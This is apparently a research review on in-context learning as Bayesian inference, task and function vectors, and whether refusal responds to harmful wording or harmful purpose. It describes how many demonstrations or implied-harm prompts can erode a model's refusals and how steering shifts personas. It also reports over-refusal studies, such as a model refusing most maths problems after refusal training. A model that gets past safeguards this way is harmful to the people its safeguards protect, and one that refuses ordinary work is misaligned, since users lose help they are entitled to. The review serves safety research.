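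Dependence between facts can also make them stronger evidence together than they would be if each were weighed separately. Suppose two people may have agreed to wear matching hats, and each wears red half the time and blue the other half whether or not they have agreed. One red hat is no evidence of an agreement, but two red hats are twice as likely with an agreement (one chance in two) as without (one in four). A monitor that adds up a suspicion score for each fact could match the model when the facts are independent, but here it would add two zeros and miss the evidence of an agreement.

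The calculation with 15 facts also groups together all the alternatives to the harmful character. One of them might be an innocent character who fits the facts just as well. If the innocent character starts out ten times more probable than the harmful one, it stays ten times more probable no matter how many such facts the model reads. Harmless examples are therefore strong evidence for a harmful task only if they fit that task better than they fit any likely innocent task.

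### A formula for the learning curve

If models do update their beliefs in this way, the theory should predict how their behaviour changes with the number of demonstrations. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula for this. With just two possible tasks, the derivation goes as follows:

1. Let ρ be the prior of the task that the demonstrations show. The alternative then has prior 1 − ρ.
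2. Treat the demonstrations as identical, and let each have probability p under the first task and q under the alternative. The probability of n demonstrations is then pⁿ under the first task and qⁿ under the alternative.
3. By Bayes' rule, the posterior of the first task is ρpⁿ / (ρpⁿ + (1 − ρ)qⁿ).
4. The model gives the next demonstration probability p if the first task is the right one and q if it isn't. Weighting these by the posteriors gives (ρpⁿ⁺¹ + (1 − ρ)qⁿ⁺¹) / (ρpⁿ + (1 − ρ)qⁿ).

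Some demonstrations are longer or more informative than others, so Arora and colleagues then replace n with Kn in the exponents, where K measures how efficiently the model learns from a demonstration.

With K = 1, prior odds of 1 to 1,000, p = 0.8 and q = 0.4, each demonstration doubles the odds, as in the table above. The model gives the expected answer a probability of 0.40 with no demonstrations, 0.60 after 10 and 0.79 after 15. This probability can never exceed p, and the prior affects how soon it rises.

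Safety training could therefore work in two ways. If it lowers the prior of a harmful task, the model needs more demonstrations before it takes up the task, but only a few more, because each demonstration multiplies the odds. If each one doubles them, cutting the prior odds from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million raises the number needed for even odds from 10 to 20. If training instead brings p down to q, so that the model can no longer recognize the harmful task, no number of demonstrations will be enough.

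### What training changes in toy models

Arora and colleagues first tested their formula on small transformers trained on GINC, with the five processes equally common. They compared it with three formulas that have no Bayesian basis: two power laws and an S-shaped logistic curve. They measured error as the typical gap between the predicted and actual probability, divided by the average actual probability. All four formulas fit the full data about equally well, with errors between 0.027 and 0.028. When fitted to only the first 5% of each learning curve, the Bayesian formula predicted the rest best, with an error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the better power law and 0.081 for the logistic curve. The priors it recovered were roughly equal, consistent with how common the processes were in training.

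The researchers then trained the models further to favour one of the five processes, as developers train a chat model to favour good behaviour. They tried SFT, using only documents from the favoured process. Small amounts of SFT strongly changed the prior but not what the models had learned about each process. Past a certain point, the prior shifted abruptly to the favoured process, and larger models needed more training to reach that point. With enough SFT, the models also became worse at predicting the other four processes.

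They also tried DPO, using pairs that each contained a preferred document from the favoured process and a document from another process. This changed the models' knowledge more deeply than SFT did. It lowered the likelihoods for all five processes, including the favoured one, probably because DPO rewards only the gap between the better and the worse document. All four curves fitted less well as DPO went on. So preference training may be able to remove knowledge of an unwanted task, but in this experiment it also damaged knowledge of the wanted one.

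### What training changes in real models

Arora and colleagues next tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters. They filled the prompts with demonstrations from two reasoning benchmarks, three yes-or-no personality tests and a set of harmful requests with compliant answers. As in other work, enough demonstrations of compliance with harmful requests made the models more likely to comply.

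The most informative comparison is between two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the base model and the one trained to follow instructions. According to the fitted formula, instruction training lowered the prior of all four unsafe behaviours (the harmful requests and the three personalities), making them less likely at the start. But it did not make them harder to learn from the prompt, and with enough demonstrations the posterior still rose almost to one. Arora and colleagues suggest that this may be because developers use much less computing power for instruction training than for pretraining.

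This result comes from one pair of older models. The priors come from fitting a formula to the models' behaviour, so they are only as trustworthy as the formula. Still, the result is consistent with the toy models after light SFT, and it would explain how a model can refuse reliably in short tests but not in long prompts.

A model that infers a harmful task need not carry it out. The average over tasks multiplies the probability of each task by the probability of an answer given that task. Safety training could in principle change the second factor, so that the model refuses whenever it infers a harmful task. More demonstrations would then make it refuse more reliably, because it would become surer that the task was harmful. But the harmful demonstrations made refusal less likely. They seem to have acted as evidence for one way of behaving over another, with the Assistant's refusals more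 probable at the start.

### Predicting the tipping point

Another way to test the theory is to change a model's belief from the inside. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, combined demonstrations with activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs. To find the pattern for a persona, they took the model's average activity on text that fits the persona and subtracted its average activity on text that doesn't. They propose that steering changes the prior and that demonstrations supply evidence, so the two should add up on a scale of log odds:

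log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

These are the (natural) log odds that the model takes on the persona. At zero, the odds are even. The symbols have the following meanings:

- N is the number of demonstrations.
- b is the log of the prior odds. A value of −6 means odds of about 1 to 400, and −9 means about 1 to 8,100.
- γ sets how much evidence the demonstrations supply.
- α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly further demonstrations lose force. At α = 0, every demonstration counts equally.
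- m is the strength of the steering, which can be negative to push against the persona.
- a is the change in log odds for each unit of steering.

The power 1 − α comes from assuming that the nth demonstration adds evidence in proportion to n^(−α), so the total over N demonstrations grows roughly as N^(1−α). With γ = 1 and α = 0.3, the first demonstration adds 1 to the log odds and the hundredth adds about 0.18.

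Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of demonstrations at which the persona becomes more likely than not:

N* = (−(a·m + b)/γ)^(1/(1−α))

With no steering and the illustrative, not measured, values γ = 1 and α = 0.3, the crossover comes at about 13 demonstrations if b = −6 and about 23 if b = −9. Safety training that made the persona 20 times less likely at the start would thus delay the crossover by only about ten demonstrations. The persona's probability also rises quickly around the crossover. With b = −6, it is 15% after 8 demonstrations, 51% after 13 and 89% after 20. For the same b, if a = 2, steering with m = 1 would bring the crossover forward from about 13 demonstrations to about 7.

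Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, using five personas: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic and two kinds of nihilist. Each demonstration asked whether the model would make a certain statement and gave the persona's answer. The researchers used up to 128 demonstrations and steered the model in both directions. They fitted the formula to some steering strengths and predicted behaviour at the rest. The predicted probabilities correlated with the actual ones at r = 0.98 (1 would be a perfect correlation), and the predicted crossover points with the actual ones at r = 0.97.

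The high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the formula has four adjustable numbers, the data are averages over 100 prompts for each setting, and many smooth S-shaped curves resemble each other. The better evidence is that the effects of steering and demonstrations added up as predicted. Steering towards a persona moved the whole learning curve left, so the model needed fewer demonstrations, and steering away from it moved the curve right.

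Most of the tests used small models and a choice between two concepts, but the larger Llama-3.1-70B gave the same correlation of 0.98. It needed only a few demonstrations to take on a persona, so larger models may cross over sooner. A task with three labels, in which the model had to learn swapped names for good and bad financial news, gave a correlation of 0.96. With very strong steering, however, the formula no longer held and answers drifted towards chance. In one small model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

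These personas are also cases of shown harm, since the demonstrations openly express the unwanted views. The formula applies equally to harmful and harmless evidence, so harmless facts that fit a harmful persona should have the same kind of effect, only with a smaller γ. Testing this requires experiments that use such facts.

### Is it really Bayesian inference?

A good fit to a Bayesian formula doesn't show that a model is Bayesian. For the seven real models of Arora and colleagues, the average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian formula and 0.160 for the logistic curve, which assumes nothing about tasks or beliefs. Arora and colleagues claim only that their results are compatible with Bayesian inference. The Bayesian formula still has the advantage that its parameters can be interpreted, unlike those of the logistic curve. Someone who wants to know what safety training changed can look at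 the prior, though this helps little if the interpretation is wrong.

The formula of Bigelow and colleagues has a related weakness. An ideal reasoner who saw independent demonstrations would count them all equally (α = 0). The formula discounts later demonstrations because real models learn more slowly than that. The discount could be a sensible allowance for overlap between demonstrations, or it could just make the curve fit.

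*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested the theory without fitting a learning curve. Suppose a model is given 50 flips of a biased coin and estimates a 30% chance of heads. It then generates another 100 flips and estimates again. The new estimate may be higher or lower in any one run, but the generated flips add no information about the coin, so the estimates should still average 30% over many runs. Statisticians call this the martingale property, and any Bayesian reasoner that treats the order of the flips as irrelevant must have it.

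Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models up to GPT-4. Given 50 coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, although GPT-4 often failed. Many drifted when they generated 100 more. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on invented patient records written in plain language. The researchers concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian, but acknowledged that their datasets were small and artificial. They suspected that instruction training made the later GPT models worse at the test.

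Order effects also count against the Bayesian theory. A Bayesian reasoner who treats the demonstrations as an unordered set should give the same answer whatever their order. But Xie and colleagues found that reordering the same four demonstrations changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points in the GINC models they had built to illustrate the theory.

Later work suggests that these failures are real but often small or brief. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian prediction. They measured how many extra bits it takes to encode the next symbol using the model's predictions instead of the ideal Bayesian ones. After 256 symbols with two possible values, such as coin flips, which carry at most one bit each, the excess was 0.020 bits for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and 0.011 bits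 for one with 14 billion. With four possible symbols, the excess was about twice as high.

Accurate predictions alone wouldn't show that the models are Bayesian, because counting how often each symbol has appeared also predicts well after 256 observations. Chlon and colleagues therefore also compared the models' predictions with plain frequencies. The predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones than to the frequencies, and the difference was largest after few observations. The models gave some probability to symbols that hadn't appeared yet, as a Bayesian would, whereas a plain frequency count gives them none.

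In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view. The model's probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with five answers from separate runs largely removed the drift. The researchers point out that settling is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it.

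These departures from Bayesian inference do little to reduce the concern about harmful tasks, which depends on evidence adding up across examples, even if the model combines it inexactly. The task a model infers can also drift as it generates text, without any new evidence, which would not happen on average with an ideal reasoner. The drift could be towards a harmful persona or away from it, and none of these tests measured which. Because the order of examples affects the result, a safety test that tries a set of examples in only one order may miss a harmful result.

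### Gradient descent and the choice of assumptions

A rival account describes in-context learning as gradient descent, the procedure developers use to train networks. Gradient descent makes many small adjustments to a network, each reducing its error on the examples. On this account, a model's layers do something similar with the demonstrations in the prompt, but through temporary internal activity instead of changes to the weights. Arora and colleagues note that this claim, like many of the Bayesian ones, concerns models trained from scratch on artificial data. Other researchers have found that the procedure varies with the task, the model's size and the stage of training.

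The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the Bayesian account is mainly about which answer a model gives, while gradient descent is a way of computing an answer. For example, when fitting a line to data, the best Bayesian answer under standard assumptions is ridge regression, a version of least squares that prefers small coefficients, and gradient descent can compute it. The difference between the accounts matters more for tasks the model has never encountered, where choosing from a list of known tasks isn't enough.

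Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues argue in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) that both kinds of behaviour can be Bayesian. They trained small transformers on three artificial problems: guessing the mix of coloured balls in an urn, fitting lines and classifying items. For each problem, they varied the number of different tasks in training and compared the models with two ideal reasoners, a memorising one limited to the tasks that appeared in training and a generalising one that covers every task that could have appeared.

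As in the experiment with linear functions that Mao and colleagues describe, the models memorised when there were few training tasks and generalised when there were many. For intermediate numbers, they first generalised and then switched to memorising with more training. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Memorising gives better predictions on the training tasks but takes a more complex program, which has to store every task. Their formula treats a model as a weighted mixture of the two reasoners. The weight is on the simpler reasoner early in training and shifts to the more accurate one as evidence for the latter builds up. With only three adjustable numbers for each problem, the formula predicted the models' outputs almost perfectly, explaining 97% of the variation for line fitting.

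This bears on the dispute because some researchers had called the generalising behaviour non-Bayesian, since it isn't optimal for the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that it can be optimal for a learner that also prefers simple solutions. They think the useful question is which assumptions make in-context learning Bayesian. With enough freedom to choose assumptions, almost any behaviour can count as rational, but they reduce this risk by making predictions that could have failed. For example, they predicted that the time before a model turns to memorising would grow more than proportionally with the number of tasks, and this held over most of the range they tested. Their account doesn't answer the martingale objection, which concerns large pretrained models rather than small ones trained on a single artificial problem.

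The account also gives a reason to doubt that GINC's failure on unseen tasks would carry over to large models. Five tasks are easy to memorise, but the web contains so many that a general method of inferring tasks may be the simpler solution. But Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorised more readily, apparently because they are less biased towards simple solutions. Both effects apply to a very large model trained on very varied text, and experiments on small transformers can't show which is stronger.

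## Where inside the model is the inferred task held?

If a model infers a latent task from its examples, its internal activity should differ between one task and another. Researchers can look for that difference and copy it into the model's activity on another prompt. For many simple tasks, this makes the model perform the original task on the new prompt.

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each token has a hidden state, a list of thousands of numbers that every layer updates by adding to it. Within a layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and small networks process each token's hidden state separately. The model predicts the next token from the last token's hidden state, so information from the demonstrations has to reach that hidden state to affect the prediction.

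### Moving a task to another prompt

Hendel and colleagues proposed that in-context learning has two steps. The earlier layers compress the demonstrations into one task vector, and the later layers apply it to the query. If S stands for the demonstrations and x for the query, then

answer = f(x; A(S))

where A turns the demonstrations into the task vector and f applies that vector. One of their prompts pairs apple with red and lime with green, then gives corn, and the model answers "yellow". An arrow separates each input from its answer.

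In an ordinary run the two steps overlap. The hidden state at the last arrow can already contain information about corn, and the later layers can still draw on the demonstrations. To separate the steps, the researchers did the following:

1. They gave the model the demonstrations, then a dummy query (plum) and an arrow.
2. They saved the arrow's hidden state after a certain layer. This was the task vector, and it could hold nothing about corn.
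3. They started a new run with only corn and an arrow.
4. At the same layer, they overwrote the arrow's hidden state with the saved vector and let the remaining layers finish.
5. They repeated this for different layers and kept the one that worked best on a separate set of questions.

The experiments covered 18 tasks with one-token answers and seven open models of up to 30 billion parameters. With the vector alone, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with demonstrations. They reached only 10–20% with neither the vector nor demonstrations. The best layer for the vector was somewhere in the middle of the network.

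Vectors from different demonstrations of the same task also resembled each other more than vectors from different tasks. When the researchers converted the vectors into words, the top ten for the capitals task included "capital" and "cities", and the top ten for translating French included "English". None of these words appeared in the prompts. The lists also contained a lot of noise.

In the conflict test, the prompt demonstrated one task and the inserted vector came from another. When the prompt demonstrated the past tense and the vector came from the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. When the prompt demonstrated picking a list's last item and the vector came from picking the first, the model picked the first 78% of the time. The later layers could still use the demonstrations, but the output mostly followed the vector, so someone who read only the prompt would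 have predicted the wrong answers. The model seems to infer the task by the middle of the network and then rely on that result more than on the text.

### Finding the heads that carry it

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that bring the task to the last token. They used causal mediation, which means changing one component at a time and measuring how the output changes:

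1. For each task, they ran the model on many ordinary prompts and averaged each head's output at the last token.
2. They shuffled the answers among the demonstrations, so that the prompt no longer showed a rule.
3. They ran the model on a shuffled prompt again, but replaced one head's output with its stored average.
4. They measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer, and averaged the result over tasks and prompts.
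5. They took the heads with the largest effect and summed their stored averages for a task. The sum is that task's function vector.

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they used only 10 of the 448 heads. They then added the vector to the hidden state of the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives the percentage of right answers on six tasks. It includes only queries that the model answered correctly with ten demonstrations, so the figures show how much of the model's ability the vector carries.

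| Model | No demonstrations | With vector | Shuffled demonstrations | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

The vector works better with shuffled demonstrations, probably because they still show the format and the possible answers and lack only the rule. This fits Min and colleagues' finding that much of the effect of demonstrations comes from their format and vocabulary.

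Todd and colleagues also added the antonym vector to ordinary sentences unrelated to the original prompts. When a sentence began with the form "The word X means", GPT-J completed it with an antonym 55.2% of the time, compared with 1.5% without the vector. Even when the sentence called for a synonym, GPT-J gave an antonym 52.7% of the time. With the vector for translation into French, it gave the meaning of "daily" as "tous les jours".

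### How far the task separates from its content

These experiments show that a model can represent a task separately from the particular words that conveyed it. The antonym vector worked on new words in new sentences, with none of the original examples in the prompt.

The separation isn't complete, though. When Todd and colleagues converted their vectors into words, most gave words from the set of answers the task allows. The vector for capitals gave Moscow, Bangkok and Paris, and the vector for plurals gave "cards" and "stocks". To test whether a function vector is little more than a list of likely answers, the researchers built new vectors that matched the original's 100 most probable words. For antonyms, accuracy fell from 48.2% with the original vector to 4.8% with the new one, so the original must have contained more than that list. For capitals, it fell only from 83.2% to 58.1%, so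 the list accounted for much of the vector's effect.

A vector for a harmful task might therefore be easier to recognise if the answers are themselves harmful. If the answers look as innocent as the demonstrations, only the rule, and not the output space, could reveal that the task is harmful.

Function vectors can be combined to some extent. Todd and colleagues took the vector for copying the last item of a list, added the one for giving the capital of the first item, and subtracted the one for copying the first item, which should produce a vector for giving the capital of the last item. With this vector, the model got 60% right, compared with 32% when it was given ordinary demonstrations of the task. The same method for French translation got only 6%, compared with 45% for demonstrations. A model thus represents the parts of at least some tasks separately, and combining such parts is one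 way it could perform a harmful task that never appeared as a whole in its training.

### How the demonstrations combine

The vector has to come from several demonstrations. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* extracted a function vector for each demonstration by blocking attention so that the last token could draw on only that demonstration and the query. A weighted sum of these vectors was close to the vector for the full prompt (an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, where 1 means the same direction). Inserting the sum into a prompt without demonstrations also produced most of the full vector's effect.

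The weights depend on how informative each demonstration is. In prompts where two of the three demonstrations fitted more than one task, the heads attended more to the unambiguous one. This preference was stronger when information could pass between the demonstrations in earlier layers. Adding vectors resembles adding evidence in log odds, and giving more weight to clear examples is roughly what a Bayesian would do.

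But in these prompts at least one demonstration showed the task clearly. A harmful task that no single demonstration shows is a harder case. If the model only summed a separate vector from each demonstration, it could add up many faint traces of the task, but it would miss a pattern that exists only between demonstrations, like the matching red hats. The model would have to pick up such a pattern in the earlier layers, where information passes between demonstrations. The experiments show that this happens, but not that it can create a task absent from every demonstration.

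Wang (2026) found in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* that some of the candidate heads in three Pythia models support the right answer and others suppress it. Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Strong effects in opposite directions can nearly cancel, so a small total effect doesn't prove that a group of heads is irrelevant to a task.

Recognising a task and carrying it out also seem to involve different activity. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma-1 2B using sparse autoencoders, networks that break hidden states into a small number of more interpretable features. They found some features that detect that a task has been performed earlier in the prompt, and others that become active just before the model performs it. For example, in "hot and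 cold", an executing feature for antonyms is active on "and". Switching off the detecting features also switched off the executing ones. If harmful tasks work the same way, a model would have a signal of the task before it starts to answer, and that signal could in principle trigger refusal.

### What a single vector leaves out

Most of these tasks are very simple and have one-word answers. Hendel and colleagues warned that more complex tasks might need more than one vector, and later work has found several that do.

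Task vectors don't always form clearly during training either. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch, mainly on fitting linear functions. Task vectors formed only with some prompt formats, and using one in place of the demonstrations gave larger errors. In deeper models, the information seemed to spread over several layers. The researchers then added a training objective that rewards a model for storing the task at a chosen place, which made the vectors much stronger without making in-context learning worse. This objective might help developers check what task a model has inferred, but so far it has been tried only on small models and artificial tasks.

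Some tasks are beyond a single vector for mathematical reasons. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, conjecture that an inserted task vector acts like one demonstration, blended from all the real ones. In a simplified transformer, one demonstration lets the model apply only a rank-one matrix, whose outputs all lie along a single direction u. Suppose the task is to swap two vectors, x and y, so that x gives y and y gives x:

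1. Since y is an output, it is a multiple of u. Since x is also an output, it is a multiple of u too.
2. So y = cx for some number c, and because the rule is linear, it sends y to cy.
3. The task requires x = cy, which means x = c²x, so c is 1 or −1.

The rule can therefore only copy its input or reverse its sign. Real models aren't this simple, but Llama-7B behaved much as predicted. With ten demonstrations, it switched letters between lower and upper case in both directions with 100% accuracy. A task vector reached 91% and 99% for the two directions separately, but only 55% when the prompt mixed them. Task vectors did better on copying (98%) and antonyms (73%), the tasks closest to the two cases that the proof allows. A harmful task that treats different inputs in opposite ways might also be hard to capture in one vector, even if the model can perform it.

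What researchers find also depends on which tokens in the prompt they examine. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, studied Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. Transferable representations, which can make a model perform the task in another prompt, formed almost only at the token just before an answer. But a simple classifier could tell which of 14 tasks the prompt contained from nearly any formatting token after the first full demonstration. The classifier also worked on tasks with a shared vocabulary, so it wasn't relying only on differences in wording.

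The transferable vectors often captured only a small part of the task. When a prompt required different operations on several words, the vector usually encoded only the first, and the representations of later operations formed at the commas before their answers. On two counting tasks, vectors recovered less than half of the models' ordinary accuracy, even after 32 demonstrations. The models kept improving at counting with more examples, so they must have been learning something the vectors didn't capture.

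The classifier result is more encouraging for safety, because a signal that persists through the prompt is easier to monitor than one that appears briefly. But the classifier was trained on labelled examples of all 14 tasks, so the result doesn't show whether it could recognise a harmful task that nobody has labelled.

Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, found a similar limit with negation. In the sentence "I do not call customer service often", finding the negation means picking out "not", and finding its scope means working out which words "not" applies to. Inserted vectors gave about 90% accuracy in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B at finding the negation, but between 0 and 50% at finding its scope, depending on the model and the answer format. The test included only sentences that the models got right with ten demonstrations,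 so the models could do the task but the vectors didn't convey it well. Inferring a purpose that depends on how the parts of a text relate to each other is probably more like finding the scope than finding the negation.

### From words to roles

None of this explains how a model gets from particular words to an abstract rule. The best account so far covers a very simple kind of rule. Suppose a prompt contains "cat dog cat" and "pen sky pen", followed by "hat cup". The next word should be "hat", because both examples have the pattern ABA. If they had the pattern ABB, the next word would be "cup". The words are arbitrary, so their meanings don't help the model predict the next one.

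Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied this task in Llama3-70B, which got it right 95% of the time after two examples. They found three stages:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the third word of each example with the first two. They mostly pass on the position of the matching word instead of the word itself, so the model represents "cat" as "same as the first", or A.
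2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the roles in the earlier examples to predict the next role, which is again A.
3. In late layers, retrieval heads find the word that has this role in the current example, "hat", and the model gives it as the answer.

The researchers tested the first two stages with pairs of prompts in which the same word ended an example but had a different role. Copying the activity of the attention heads in these stages from one prompt to the other shifted the answer towards the other rule. Switching off the most important heads of any of the three types quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero.

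The symbolic induction heads were largely the same heads that produce function vectors (the two scores correlated at 0.82). This suggests that, on tasks like this one, a function vector results from a computation over roles.

This is the closest anyone has come to finding the mechanism of analogy in a language model. As in Gentner's account, the model keeps a relation and drops most of the attributes. But "same as" is one of the simplest relations, and this experiment didn't test connected systems of relations. The heads also kept some information about the specific words, which Yang and colleagues suggest may be why models reason better about some subjects than others.

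A model's training data affects whether it develops such roles at all. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on the same two patterns. To measure abstraction, they swapped the internal representation of one role for the other and counted how often the answer changed to match. The answer almost never changed to match in networks trained on 200 examples, but always did in those trained on 100,000. Network design mattered much less, and even networks without attention developed abstract roles.

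In one version, every word had the same role throughout training, so a network could succeed by memorising which words were A and which were B. These networks did almost perfectly on ordinary tests, but swapping the roles had almost no effect. When the researchers reversed the words' roles, networks with a small vocabulary failed, while those with a larger one still worked. Refusal training may allow a similar shortcut, in which a model learns to refuse based on harmful wording, although a toy result can't show that real models do this.

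### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have located, inside a model, a harmful task that the model inferred from harmless demonstrations. The studies of task and function vectors use tasks involving capitals, antonyms and letter patterns. The studies of harmful characters mostly look at fine-tuning. For example, *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far training data shifts a model's activity along an "evil" direction, and *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* compares a model's internal features before and after harmful training. *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues) used harmless facts in the prompt, as did Kim and colleagues, but the evidence in both cases comes from the models' answers.

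The closest evidence from inside a model comes from *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* by Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026). They gave Llama 3.3 70B up to 32 biographical questions and answers that pointed to a historical figure without naming them. They used a truth probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the hidden state whether the model treats a statement as true. The model still represented the figure's outdated beliefs as false, but less so than other false statements on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. This effect was about half as strong as when a system prompt described the figure openly, and it didn't appear with neutral facts or facts about a mixture of people. The result shows that harmless facts can change a model's internal activity in a way that fits one character, but it doesn't show where the model holds the character.

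Existing tools allow a direct test. Researchers could give a model harmless facts that fit a harmful character, save the hidden state just before it answers, and insert that state into a prompt without the facts. If the character appeared in the model's answers to that prompt, they would have found a transferable representation of it. As a control, they could repeat the test with facts drawn from several different people. Lu and colleagues have extracted directions for many kinds of character, so researchers could also check whether the model's internal activity moves towards a harmful character's direction as the facts accumulate, and whether it does so before the answers change.

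## Does refusal respond to harmful wording or to harmful purpose?

Refusal training might teach a model to refuse text with the words, phrases and topics typical of the harmful requests it trained on (the wording hypothesis). Or it might teach the model to work out what a request is for and refuse if the purpose is harmful (the purpose hypothesis).

The hypotheses make different predictions only for harmless requests with alarming wording and harmful requests with ordinary wording. Someone who asks how to kill a Python process is making the first kind of request, because he only wants to stop a computer program. An example of the second kind is a user who mentions that his former wife has moved away to escape him, and later asks which schools are near her sister's house. His purpose is probably harmful, although none of his words are alarming.

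| Request | Wording hypothesis | Purpose hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful purpose, alarming words | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harmless purpose, alarming words | Refuses | Answers |
| Harmful purpose, mild words | Answers | Refuses |
| Harmless purpose, mild words | Answers | Answers |

A safety test that uses only the first and last kinds can't distinguish between the hypotheses, however well the model scores. Implied harm belongs in the third row because every demonstration and the query are mild. A model could also respond partly to wording and partly to purpose.

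### Harmless phrases that cause refusals

If refusal depends on wording, a model should also refuse harmless phrases that often accompanied harm in its training data. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests this. It defines a refusal trigger as the harmless part of a harmful training request. For example, a request for help with a video of fake customer testimonials contains the phrases "can you help me" and "create a video". Training a model to refuse this request links those phrases to refusal too.

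The researchers extracted the triggers with the help of GPT-4o:

1. GPT-4o listed the harmless events in each harmful training request.
2. It rewrote the request, changing only what it had to in order to remove the harm. A request about stealing documents from a locked office cabinet became one about retrieving them legally and securely.
3. The researchers gave the rewritten request back to GPT-4o as an ordinary question. If GPT-4o answered it, they kept it as a trigger. Otherwise they repeated the extraction.
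4. GPT-4o paraphrased each trigger at three increasing distances from the original. At the third, the cabinet had disappeared and only a general question about obtaining office documents remained.

They then trained an "uncensored" version of Llama 3. It refused only 3.6% of the triggers before training, so almost all its later refusals came from the new training. After training on refusals mixed with ordinary instructions, with a fifth of the weight on the refusals, it refused 71.4% of the triggers and 45.4% of the most distant paraphrases. After training on refusals alone, it refused 100% of the triggers and 96.4% of those paraphrases.

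Training on a mix of refusals and ordinary instructions gives the better evidence, since a model trained only on refusals may simply learn to refuse everything. But even after the mixed training, this model refused 96% of school maths problems in the main tests, although they have little in common with harmful requests. Much of the refusal was therefore indiscriminate, and only the drop from 71.4% to 45.4% clearly depends on how similar the requests were to those used in training.

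Xue and colleagues also compared hidden states, this time in Llama 2. They measured the cosine similarity between the hidden states at the last token of each trigger and of each harmless test question, averaged over every layer from the 15th onwards. For each test question, they found the 5, 10, 15 or 20 most similar triggers. The questions the model refused were closer to their nearest triggers than those it answered. This is a correlation, and it comes from a model trained on refusals alone, but it fits the idea that refusal spreads to whatever resembles the training requests.

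Finished chat models do much better on harmless requests in alarming words. XSTest is a set of 250 such requests, including the one about the Python process. In *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 4.4% of them but 21.9% of the harmless requests in another set. So the simplest wording hypothesis, that an alarming word is enough to cause a refusal, is false for this model. But developers could have achieved the low refusal rate on XSTest by adding harmless requests that look harmful to the training data, and a model can learn such exceptions without learning to infer purposes in general.

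### Dangers that nobody mentions

Mildly worded harm is harder to test, because researchers must make sure the harm is really there. *OOD-MMSafe* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 455 pairs of an image and a question. The question sounds innocent, but the image shows why a straightforward answer could be dangerous. An example would be a question about how to keep a tent warm, paired with a photograph of a charcoal grill inside the tent.

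Two language models graded each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it identified the hazard. A score of 0 counted as a failure, meaning that the tested model missed the hazard, whether or not it should have refused. The researchers repeated the test twice, first with the questions rewritten to state a malicious intent, then with the original questions plus a safety policy for the relevant category of harm. The table gives the failure rates in per cent.

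| Model | Original question | Malicious intent stated | Original question with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34.5 | 1.5 | 7.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.7 | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| o4-mini | 52.5 | 0.2 | 31.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 51.0 | 4.8 | 17.6 |

Wen and colleagues conclude that current safety training largely teaches models to match surface patterns. The drop from 34.5% to 1.5% is large, but it is weaker evidence for the wording hypothesis than it looks, because the rewriting also changed the user's purpose from something harmless, such as warming a tent, to hurting somebody. A model that tracked purpose perfectly would also respond differently to the two versions. The researchers had also selected questions that leading models got wrong, so the failure rates in the first column are higher than they would be on a typical sample.

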